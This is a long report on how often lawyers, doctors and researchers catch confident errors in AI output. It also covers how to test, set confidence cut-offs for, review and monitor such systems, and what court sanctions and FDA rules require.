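People may not be able to tell whether an AI has influenced them for better or worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change, so the ratings tracked whether the AI had changed students' minds, regardless of whether their accuracy improved.

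### Lawyers and researchers

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. No published trial appears to have measured how many lawyers or scientists catch errors planted in AI-written legal or scientific work.

The trials with law students measure the quality of the finished work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave students OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal tool that retrieves sources, or no AI. Both tools improved the work, and the retrieval tool did so without adding hallucinations. These results are only indirect evidence of whether students catch errors, because a clean final draft can mean the student caught the errors or the tool made few.

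A second trial came closer to measuring judgement. In University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 students wrote a legal memo and then revised it with AI. Weak drafts often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. The students used Gemini 2.5 Pro and had only 20 minutes to revise, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose writer had commented on a draft of the study. Some of this pattern would appear without AI, because people tend to follow an unusually good draft with a more ordinary one. Still, the pattern fits the medical finding that people accept changes they should reject.

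Court records show errors that lawyers missed, but not how often lawyers catch them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions an October 2026 case in which a person who had written several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Encountering errors may lead people to check more. In a survey of Indian law students in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. These ratings are self-reported, and students who check more may simply find more fabrications.

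There is even less evidence on whether researchers catch the errors. In *The effectiveness of large language models in medical AI research for physicians* (2025), 64 junior eye doctors had two weeks to build a system that recognises cataracts. With ChatGPT-3.5, 87.5% finished the project, compared with 25.0% without it. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show whether the doctors noticed mistakes in the code or analysis.

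The medical results may carry over better to misread precedents and flawed experiments than to invented cases. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a case exists, but to find a misread precedent or a flawed experiment, a lawyer or scientist has to repeat much of the original reasoning, as a doctor does to check a diagnosis.

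### Gains against harms

Wrong advice can do great damage and the system can still be worth using, if right advice helps and is common enough. Let g be the gain in accuracy from right advice, h the loss from wrong advice, and q the share of advice that is wrong. The system improves accuracy overall when (1 − q) × g is greater than q × h, or

q < g / (g + h)

The first Qazi trial can't provide these numbers because it had no group without advice. If its gap on the altered cases was about 23 points, that gap is the sum of the gain (g) and the loss (h), but the size of each is unknown. If the gain was 5 points and the loss 18, the system would do net harm when more than 22% of its advice was wrong. With a gain of 15 and a loss of 8, that threshold would be 65%. The missing comparison therefore matters for deciding whether to use the system, as well as for naming the bias.

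In most trials that left the advice unaltered, the gains were larger. Cusacovich and colleagues found that seeing the AI's suggestions raised the share of cases in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%, even though the AI's leading suggestion was wrong in more than a third of consultations. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The benefit came mostly in hard cases, and in the easiest quarter doctors did 7.7 points worse with the AI. Part of that contrast is an artefact, because the researchers defined a case as hard if the doctors without AI had done badly on it.

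Breast screening has the best evidence from real patients, though the AI there reads images and isn't a chatbot. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did very poorly when given wrong suggestions for the same kind of image, but 30% of the suggestions in their main test were wrong. The two results are compatible because the experiment measured how people respond to an error, while the trial measured the overall effect of a system in use.

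Averages give equal weight to a diagnosis gained and a diagnosis lost, even though one patient may have a rash and the other a bleed in the brain. They also leave out what happens to the reviewers' skills. At four Polish centres, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the doctors did lose some skill, they would also be less able to notice what the AI misses.

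## How should a system be tested and used so that its confident errors are caught?

Professionals overlook many errors in AI output even after training, so a hospital, law firm or laboratory needs a procedure that doesn't depend on constant vigilance. The procedure described here has five steps: testing the system on local cases, deciding which answers to accept without review, testing whether the system revises its conclusions, organising the work so that errors are found, and continuing to check after adoption.

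### Test on local cases

A vendor's accuracy figures describe the vendor's test cases, and a system can do much worse elsewhere. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* tested two small language models on sorting patients' messages by what the patient wanted. The models scored about 20 points lower on messages from a national consultation website than on messages from one hospital's own service.

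Two studies of medical prediction systems that aren't language models show what can go wrong when a system is used on data from a new source. The system in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* detected 92.7% of the eye disease that needed referral in images like those it had trained on, but only 35.0% in images from another source. Its AUROC also fell from 0.984 to 0.795, which means it had become worse at ranking images with the disease above those without it. The thyroid cancer model in *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* still ranked patients well at a new site, with an AUROC near 0.90, but only about 61 patients had the predicted outcome for every 100 it forecast. A hospital can use local data to correct inflated risk figures, but this doesn't restore lost ranking ability, and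 recalibrating the eye system recovered only part of its performance.

Published studies seldom report the figures a buyer needs. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 medical studies and found that only a minority reported calibration, few measured abstention, and only nine took place in real clinical work.

To test a system locally, a hospital or firm can take recent cases with settled outcomes, remove the outcomes, and record the system's answer and confidence for each. The people who decide the right answer shouldn't see the system's answer first. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends following this with a silent run, in which the system works on live cases but its output doesn't influence care. A silent run can reveal problems that don't show up in old records, such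 as laboratory results that arrive too late for the system to use.

A clean result on a small sample proves less than it seems to. If a system's true error rate is 5%, it will still get 60 answers in a row right 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). So 60 answers with no errors rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 5%. For *n* answers with no errors, the limit is

Highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 / n

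| Answers checked | Errors found | Highest plausible error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 60 | 3 | 12% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 15 | 8% |

These limits assume that the cases are independent. Twenty answers about one patient are closer to one case than to twenty, because a single misreading can make them all wrong. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) calculated how many answers to questions about medical images a hospital could accept with a guaranteed error rate of at most 20%. One of their question sets had nearly 12 questions per image. Using confidence signals with no medical training, they could accept up to 11.5% of the answers in that set when they counted each question as a separate case, but none when they counted each image as one case.

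A test sample can also be large enough overall but include too few of the most dangerous cases. If 5% of a hospital's cases combine two diseases with overlapping symptoms, a test of 300 cases will include about 15 of them. Even if the system gets all 15 right, its true error rate on such cases could still be 18%. Nazzal found that GPT-4.1-nano was underconfident overall, with its overconfidence concentrated in one such group. The tester should therefore name the most dangerous kinds of case in advance and collect extra examples of each.

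### Choose which answers to accept

In selective prediction, a system's answer is used only if its confidence is above a cut-off, and a person handles the other cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two quantities that a cut-off trades against each other. Coverage is the share of cases in which the system's answer is used, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Plotting one against the other for every cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve.

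The table shows three points on an illustrative curve for 1,000 contract clauses. As in the checking rule at the start of the report, an undetected fault costs $10,000, and a review costs $600 and finds 80% of faults.

| Accepted without review | Error rate among accepted answers | Errors accepted | Error rate in the newly added group | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surest 60% | 2% | 12 | 2% | $556,000 |
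| Surest 80% | 5% | 40 | 14% | $660,000 |
| 100% | 11% | 110 | 35% | $1,100,000 |

With these costs, review saves money when the chance of error is above 7.5%. Suppose the firm raises the share of answers it accepts without review from 60% to 80%, starting with those in which the system is most confident. This adds 200 clauses containing 28 errors, a rate of 14%, so the firm should review them, even though the error rate across all the accepted answers would be only 5%. The cut-off should depend on the error rate of the answers just above it, not on the average. If a fault cost only $3,000, review would save money above 25%, and the firm could accept the full 80%. If a fault cost $100,000, the firm should review everything.

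As Luo and colleagues point out, the curve depends on how well the confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination), not on its calibration. One model in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) gave the same confidence, 93.7%, for every patient and was right 68.3% of the time, so no cut-off could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A separate program, trained on comparisons between the language model and a conventional statistical model, separated them moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

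A buyer shouldn't adopt a round number as the confidence cut-off for accepting answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried accepting every answer with at least 80% confidence from five open models. This accepted some answers in 28 combinations of model, signal and question set, and in 12 of those, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong. Choosing the lowest cut-off that kept errors under 20% on local cases did little better, failing on new questions in 14 of 36 combinations. When many cut-offs are tried, the one that looks best may have done well on the sample partly by chance. When the researchers added a statistical margin to allow for this, only 1 of 20 cut-offs failed.

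With the margin, some signals no longer justify accepting any answers. Using 500 local questions, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could accept 48.7% of one model's answers under the 20% limit. When they pooled the five models, no method could guarantee an error rate of 5%. Those models answered between 31% and 72% of the questions correctly, so a stronger system should allow more answers to be accepted. But a hospital that needs very few errors may still have to review every answer.

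### Conformal prediction

Instead of accepting or rejecting one answer, conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. Suppose a hospital has 99 local cases with known diagnoses, and the system assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. For every case, the hospital calculates

Score = 1 − probability assigned to the true diagnosis

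A high score means that the system gave the correct diagnosis a low probability. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest, say 0.85. For a new patient, the hospital keeps every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis the system gives at least a 15% chance.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the system is poorly calibrated or inaccurate. A poor system produces larger sets, and a doctor who receives nine diagnoses learns that the system can't narrow the problem down.

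The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose a fifth of patients are complicated. Sets that include the true diagnosis for 97.5% of routine patients and only 60% of complicated ones would still average 90%. The true diagnosis must also be among the candidates the system scores. Most legal arguments and research conclusions have no fixed list of candidates, so the basic method suits them poorly.

The guarantee also requires exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could trade places without changing the probabilities. A change in the patients or the software can break this condition. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and questions the same but varied two settings that operators often adjust: how precisely the computer stores the model's numbers, and temperature, which controls how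 evenly the model spreads its probabilities.

In Doula and Mühlhäuser's main example, eight small models produced sets of answers that were meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The sets did so 90.2% of the time when the researchers set the cut-off with the same settings that the models later used. With cut-offs from other settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%. Some other mismatches did little harm or made the sets too cautious, so an operator can't predict the effect without a test. If the settings may vary, the researchers suggest calculating a cut-off for each combination and using the most cautious one, which restores the guarantee for those combinations but makes the sets larger.

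### The price of caution

A system can also avoid dangerous errors by rarely telling anyone that they are safe. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 Thinking on the records of 216 patients in a Turkish intensive care unit who had survived bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Such patients can develop delayed cerebral ischemia, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply, typically 3 to 14 days after the bleed. The model and two specialists rated each patient's risk of this complication as low, moderate or high, using the information available on days 1, 3 and 5. Sixty patients developed it, 141 did not, and 15 cases were unclear.

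| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Specialist 1 | Specialist 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rated "low" among patients who developed the complication | 3.3–11.7% | 11.7–15.0% | 16.7–23.3% |
| Rated "low" among patients who did not | 30.5% | about 53% | about 53% |

The model did best on the first row, which measures false reassurance, because it used the label "low" less often than the specialists. It was no better at telling the two groups apart, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 against their 0.71 to 0.76. Averaged over the three assessments, it falsely reassured 4 of the 60 patients with the complication, between 3 and 10 fewer than a specialist did. But it also failed to give a "low" rating to about 32 more of the 141 patients without the complication, who might have had extra scans or closer monitoring as a result. That is between 3 and 11 over-triaged patients for each false reassurance avoided.

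A hospital might well accept this trade-off for a complication that can kill or disable, but it should do so deliberately. The specialists could have made a similar trade-off by lowering their own thresholds. The study covers one hospital and excludes patients who died in the first days, so the ratio may differ elsewhere.

The model's stated confidence would have been a poor basis for selection, mainly because it barely differed between right and wrong predictions. It averaged about 74% when the prediction was right and 73% when it was wrong. Overconfidence was a smaller problem, since roughly a quarter of the predictions with at least 75% confidence were wrong, which is not far from what that figure implies.

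### Test revision directly

The tests so far take only one answer per case, so they can't show whether the system revises its answer when it should. Suppose a 68-year-old man has sudden pain in his side and blood in his urine, and the system suggests a kidney stone with 85% confidence. The tester saves this exchange and continues it in four separate runs.

| Added to the saved exchange | Appropriate response |
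| --- | --- |
| Nothing except a request for the current diagnosis | No change |
| A scan that shows a 7 cm bulge in the aorta with blood around it | A ruptured aorta becomes the leading diagnosis, and the system calls for a surgeon |
| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | A kidney stone stays in the lead |
| A note that the patient has moved to another bed | No change |

The tester should report how many cases the system passes in both the second and third runs, along with the separate pass rate for each run. A system that never changes its answer passes every objection test and fails every evidence test, and one that always gives way does the opposite. The joint count is needed because the separate rates don't determine it. If a system responds properly to the decisive fact in 80 of 100 cases and to the bare objection in 90, it could pass both in anywhere from 70 to 80 cases.

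The size of the change matters as well as its direction. From the system's confidence before and after, the tester can calculate how strong it took the evidence to be:

Implied likelihood ratio = new odds / old odds

If a system's confidence in a kidney stone falls from 85% to 60% after a scan, the odds fall from 5.7 to 1.5, about a quarter of what they were. The system has treated the scan result as only about four times as likely without a stone as with one, when a doctor would consider it close to conclusive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies the same idea to research, using results that support a hypothesis, refute it or settle nothing. On average, every model's confidence moved in the right direction after supporting and refuting results, but Qwen3 without its thinking mode overreacted, an error that a test that checked only direction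 would miss.

Many systems give a written list of diagnoses without probabilities. For these, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) rates revision in response to evidence on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the system didn't revise after important evidence, or revised in the wrong direction. A 3 means it revised in the right direction but didn't properly consider the strength of the evidence or the initial likelihood. A 5 requires a proportionate change that doesn't count related findings twice.

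*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) presents a more complete version of the test, with 36 scenarios from 12 fields, including law, healthcare and science. It tests evidence alone, pressure alone, both together, and neither. It also includes controls that resemble the evidence or pressure but lack its force, such as a manager who appears in the conversation without favouring a conclusion. Without such a control, a tester might blame pressure for a change caused by the presence of another speaker.

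Results from open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters suggest that a system should be tested on the kind of output people will act on. Qwen3-8B responded more to evidence than to pressure when it chose between supporting and opposing a claim, but more to pressure when it recommended an action. In another run on the same scenarios, its recommendations followed evidence more, so the test settings should also match those in actual use.

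The second precaution is to repeat each run. Llama 3.1-8B gave the same choice three times in a row in only 48.6% of conditions, compared with about 98% for the other two models. A single changed answer from such a model may be due to chance. The third is to check whether an instruction to resist pressure pushes the system's answers away from the user's position. With such an instruction, Gemma 3 12B's probabilities moved less toward the user's position but moved more in total, because some of them now moved away from it.

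When testers give a system a fact that contradicts its answer, the fact should sometimes be good news. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, changed the breathing measurements in real intensive care records and asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within a day. Strongly worsening measurements raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while equally strong improvement lowered it by only 26. Part of this gap arose because low estimates have more room to rise than to fall, but a smaller gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. A system tested only on deteriorating patients could pass, and its high risk estimates could then keep recovering patients in intensive care for too long.

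### Arrange the work so that errors surface

A professional can record her own view before she sees the system's answer. She can then compare the two, and she has a record of what she would have done. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people and found that they reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than simple explanations did.

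Other results are less favourable. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing people to think also made them rely less on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's analysis first. Recording a view first is most useful when professionals are about as good as the system or have information that it lacks. They should also keep that view from the system until it has answered, because the AI in the Everett trial often repeated the clinician's diagnoses.

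Every claim a decision depends on should have a source, down to the page or the line of the results file, and someone should open it. Checking a precise reference is much faster than repeating the research, and that seems to affect whether people check at all. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking them took less effort than solving the task. Opening the sources will expose a misread ruling or a misplaced number but not one that was left out, so someone also has to search for evidence against the conclusion.

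A reviewer should receive the question and the raw material, but not the first conclusion. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang gave Qwen3-8B the same current patient data with different earlier risk estimates. Changing only the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. The researchers had assigned the earlier estimates regardless of the patient's condition, although in practice an earlier estimate can be useful information. Telling the model to consider the evidence first, or to avoid anchoring on the earlier estimate, didn't make it update reliably.

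A reviewer who starts from the patient's chart or the contract has to reach a conclusion independently, and any disagreement with the original conclusion shows where to look for an error. In Song's test, a fresh copy of the model instead reviewed the finished work, which already contained the conclusion.

Finally, the professional can write down which findings would reopen the case. For the man with a suspected kidney stone, the list might include a fall in blood pressure, a scan with no stone, and pain that persists after six hours. She makes the list before any of these findings appear, when she has no reason to explain them away. A nurse or a simple program can then watch for each item and notify her, even if neither could have made the diagnosis.

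### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, July 2026) turns a similar discipline into software for research agents. Its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives every hypothesis an entry in a permanent log. The agent states the hypothesis, a result the hypothesis predicts, and an initial probability. To change that probability, the agent must attach a piece of evidence and explain the change. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above and refuted only at 20% or below. An agent that can't test a hypothesis further must shelve it and give a reason.

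The agent ran on GPT-5.5 and studied why a computer model of atomic forces favours particular crystal structures in three families of compounds. In one run it gave a textbook explanation, based on how electrons distort a crystal, a 50% chance, then lowered this to 14% in light of the evidence and marked the explanation as refuted. It gave a refined version a 58% chance, then lowered that to 18% and marked it as refuted too. The log records every step, so a scientist can see which result changed the agent's belief and calculate the implied likelihood ratio, which was about 1/6 for the first explanation.

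For comparison, Takahara and Mizoguchi did three runs of an agent with the same model and scientific tools but an ordinary planning program. It spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on belief updates. This partly reflects the design, since only the first agent had a tool for recording beliefs, and the other might have revised its beliefs without recording it. The experiment shows that the protocol makes the agent's reasoning visible, but not that the conclusions were right more often, because nobody knew the correct answers in advance.

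A more serious weakness of the protocol is that the agent itself certifies that its evidence is sound and chooses how far to move its belief. The agent ended up supporting every hypothesis that started above 70%. These hypotheses may all have been good, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Takahara and Mizoguchi propose having a separate auditor or automatic checks verify the evidence, and the log would make either easier to add. Weaker models also used the protocol badly. In one of its three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any hypothesis.

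### Monitor after adoption

Once a cut-off is in place, people look mainly at the answers below it, so errors among the accepted answers can go unnoticed for months. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of accepted answers, as if the system had flagged them. Suppose a hospital checks 60 a month and investigates if it finds 4 or more errors. At a true error rate of 2%, about 3% of months will produce a false alarm. If the rate triples to 6%, the chance of an alarm is 49% in any one month and 87% within three months. To detect the increase sooner, the hospital would have to check more answers.

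Ferreira and Rosa list other useful signals: how often professionals override the system, how much they edit its drafts, how often they escalate a case, and which incidents they report. Near misses belong in the log too, because an error that someone caught by luck may get through next time. A change in the override rate is hard to interpret by itself, since a fall can mean that the system has improved or that people have stopped checking. A manager can tell the two apart by adding a few known errors to practice cases and counting how many the reviewers find. Only 9 of the 78 studies in Ferreira and Rosa's review described any monitoring after deployment.

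Every new version of the model needs a new test, and Doula and Mühlhäuser's results suggest that a change of settings does too. Users may not know when the version or settings have changed. Ay and colleagues could record only the label "GPT-5.5 Thinking", because the ChatGPT website showed no stable version number. A buyer can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, or rerun a small set of saved cases every week and look for unexpected differences. The cases should stay private so that they don't end up in a later model's training data.

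### A brief, a diagnosis and a data analysis

The same sequence takes a different form in each profession.

| Step | Legal brief | Diagnosis | Data analysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local test | Past motions from the same court, with known authorities | Recent patients with confirmed diagnoses | Finished analyses with known results, some with planted faults |
| Accept without full review | Dates and party names that match the file | Routine summaries, if the local test supports it | Formatting and unit conversions that pass automatic tests |
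| Revision test | Add a ruling that overturns the main precedent | Add a test result that excludes the leading diagnosis | Add a note that two treatment groups had swapped labels |
| Surfacing errors | A second lawyer gets the facts and the question, not the draft | The doctor lists her diagnoses before seeing the system's | A second analyst starts from the raw data |
| Monitoring | Log every citation that someone corrects before filing | Compare accepted diagnoses with later outcomes | Rerun one accepted analysis in ten |

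The lawyer still opens every authority cited in the brief, however confident the system is, because the court holds her responsible for all of them. Later results often show whether the diagnosis was right, though sometimes too late for the patient. The second analyst can work from the written plan for the data analysis, and doing so would have exposed the four missing runs that Claude Fable 5's own checker missed.

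### Evidence and cost

Randomized experiments have tested only parts of the fourth step. They support cognitive forcing in some settings but not others, and the trial of traffic-light warnings suggests that a case-by-case signal from other models can help doctors. Statistical theory supports the sample sizes and the conformal guarantee if their assumptions hold. The revision test, the blind reviewer, the list of findings that would reopen a case and the monitoring scheme are based on reasoning from failures that earlier experiments found. No trial appears to have compared an organisation that follows the whole sequence with one that doesn't.

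The main practical objection to checking is that it can offset the time the system saves, as Ferreira and Rosa found. They also found that most estimates of time saved came from controlled tasks. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who followed the instructions to answer before seeing the AI's analysis took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the analysis first, so forming an independent view added about 15% to the time per case.

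Whether the system still saves time depends mostly on how long a check takes compared with doing the work by hand. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to answer a research question herself and five minutes to get an answer from the system. For 100 questions, she checks the 40 least certain answers and a random 6 of the other 60.

| Review | Total time for 100 questions |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 100 hours |
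| Selective review, 30 minutes per check | 31 hours |
| Selective review, 55 minutes per check | 51 hours |
| Every answer reviewed, 55 minutes per check | 100 hours |

In the last row, the lawyer saves no time. She may still want to buy the system as a second opinion to improve her work.

The local test also takes time. Marking 300 cases at half an hour each takes 150 hours. At a saving of 69 hours per 100 questions, the firm recovers that time after about 220 questions, but it may have to repeat the test when the model is updated. A large hospital may ask that many questions within days, while a lawyer who works alone may not ask that many before the next update.

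## Who answers for a confident error, and what do the rules require?

In law, medicine and research, the person who signs a document is responsible for its content, even if a machine wrote it. A judge or a journal's reader usually can't see how a document was produced, so they rely on the person who signed it. If an AI system states a doubtful rule firmly and a lawyer signs the brief, the court receives it as her own firm statement. This principle is harder to apply when several people share the drafting, checking and signing, or when the system's developer knew about a weakness and the user did not.

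### The lawyer's duty to verify

The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) applies them to generative AI. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) summarises the main duties. A lawyer must understand a tool's benefits and risks or consult someone who does, and must review its output carefully enough to avoid telling a court something false. Managers must set policies and supervise the people who use AI. The opinion is advisory, but Rule 11 of the federal civil rules is binding. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a sound basis.

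The word "reasonable" leaves open how much checking is enough. The Supreme Court of Florida left less room for argument in two rulings of 28 May (*In re*, 2026). Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing in the state's courts, including a person without a lawyer, must represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". An older part of the rule, on whether a document has good grounds, covers only what the signer knows and believes. The new part has no such limit, so a lawyer who cites a fake case seems to break it even if they honestly believed the case was real. After a hearing, the court can impose penalties ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

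The Florida rule clearly covers invented cases and probably covers false quotations. It may not cover a real decision that doesn't support the lawyer's point, since "accurately cited" could refer only to the case's name and reference. It may also not cover an overruled case, since a brief can cite one accurately.

The same rulings bar Florida's lower courts from requiring lawyers to disclose their use of AI, which several had begun to do. The justices wanted one rule for the whole state. Disclosure also becomes less informative as more lawyers use AI, because it doesn't show the judge which citations to doubt. Elsewhere, a federal court in Texas has a local rule that requires lawyers who use generative AI to verify the content. The federal appeals court above it considered a certification rule but decided that existing rules were enough.

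### How courts divide the blame

When a lawyer from another state takes a case, the court often requires a local lawyer to join the filings. Local counsel may sign a brief without having written any of it, and courts disagree about how much blame that deserves.

| Case | Lawyers mainly responsible | Lawyers who signed but did not draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware federal court | $3,000 sanctions against two lawyers | Broke conduct rules, no fine |
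| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, Oregon | $15,500 penalty and 85% of the other side's fees | 15% of the fees, about $14,200 |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, Mississippi | $2,500 and $3,500, barred from the district for two years | $1,000 each, removed from the case |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar | The same |

In the Delaware case, local counsel told the judge that he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The Oregon court was less forgiving, finding that local counsel had wilfully failed to take a meaningful part in the case despite a warning, as UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports. If judges routinely excused lawyers who receive a brief late, local counsel would have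 less reason to insist on seeing it early.

The Oregon court set its penalty at $500 for each of 15 fake cases and $1,000 for each of eight real authorities with false quotations. It also dismissed the clients' claims permanently. The court was this severe partly because, after the other side exposed the fakes, the lawyer deleted them from the briefs but left the statements of law they had supported. The court called this a "coverup". A lawyer who learns that the only authority for a point doesn't exist should find another or become less confident in the point.

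The most severe of these orders came from a federal court in Alabama, in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*. A lawyer had filed several documents with fabricated citations, and the judge found that he had acted in bad faith, caused significant delays and wasted resources. The judge ordered him to pay the other side more than $55,000 for the time its lawyers spent on the fabrications, referred him to the state bar and recommended that it find him incompetent to practise. For twelve months, the order must also appear in every case in which he acts as counsel.

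Lawyers are still responsible for errors in their filings when they use a professional AI tool. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer used an AI product made for legal research. The cases in his briefs were all real, but the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated two decisions. The appeals court credited his prompt and candid answer, but refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. In all 19 matters that Vaquill AI lists, the courts penalised lawyers or law firms, not the tools' developers. Those proceedings concerned the conduct of the people who filed the documents, so they didn't settle whether the developers were also at fault.

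### Have sanctions reduced the errors?

By Vaquill AI's count of Charlotin's database, American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 10 October. The daily rate more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. These counts don't measure changes in the risk per AI-assisted filing, but they give no sign that sanctions have brought the problem under control. In March 2026 a federal appeals court wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate" and fined two lawyers $15,000 each.

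Larger fines may also do little if lawyers trust the system too much. Suppose an unchecked brief has a 20% chance of containing a fake case, and courts notice half of the briefs that do. Checking a brief costs $600 and would catch every fake case. With a $10,000 fine, a lawyer who doesn't check loses an average of $1,000 per brief, so checking is worthwhile. But if she believes the chance of a fake case is only 2%, she expects to lose $100 and skips the check. The fine would have to exceed $60,000 to change her mind. If she knew the true rate, any fine above $6,000 would be enough.

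Penalties can also encourage lawyers to hide errors unless courts reward candour. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. A federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months after one of them told it three times that nobody used AI. It is unknown whether such rulings make other lawyers more candid.

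### Medical software and the doctor's review

American law exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) guidance explains how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current text, dated 29 January. Exempt software must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
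- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional's decision instead of replacing it.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Under the last condition, a product stays exempt only if a clinician can review the basis for its output. A company can still sell software that fails this condition, but as a device under the FDA's oversight. The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by explaining in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data about the patient. Developers may use other methods to meet the condition.

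Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review, and the FDA notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. For example, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can avoid regulation as a device, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours can't. The law firm Covington points out in *5 key takeaways from FDA’s revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

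The 2026 guidance is also more permissive in one respect. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a program that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the new approach as more hands-off, with more products reaching the market without FDA review.

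This relaxation depends on calibration, because the software has to rate the alternatives as improbable before the doctor sees its output. A system that assigns far too high a probability to acid reflux could leave a heart attack off the list. The doctor could review all the evidence for reflux and still not notice the omission. Doctors can also miss errors in advice they are able to review, as the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did.

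Patients who consult a system themselves have no professional to review its advice. The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, but it follows separate policies on when to enforce the device requirements. Covington notes that the new guidance adds nothing on consumer tools.

### Malpractice

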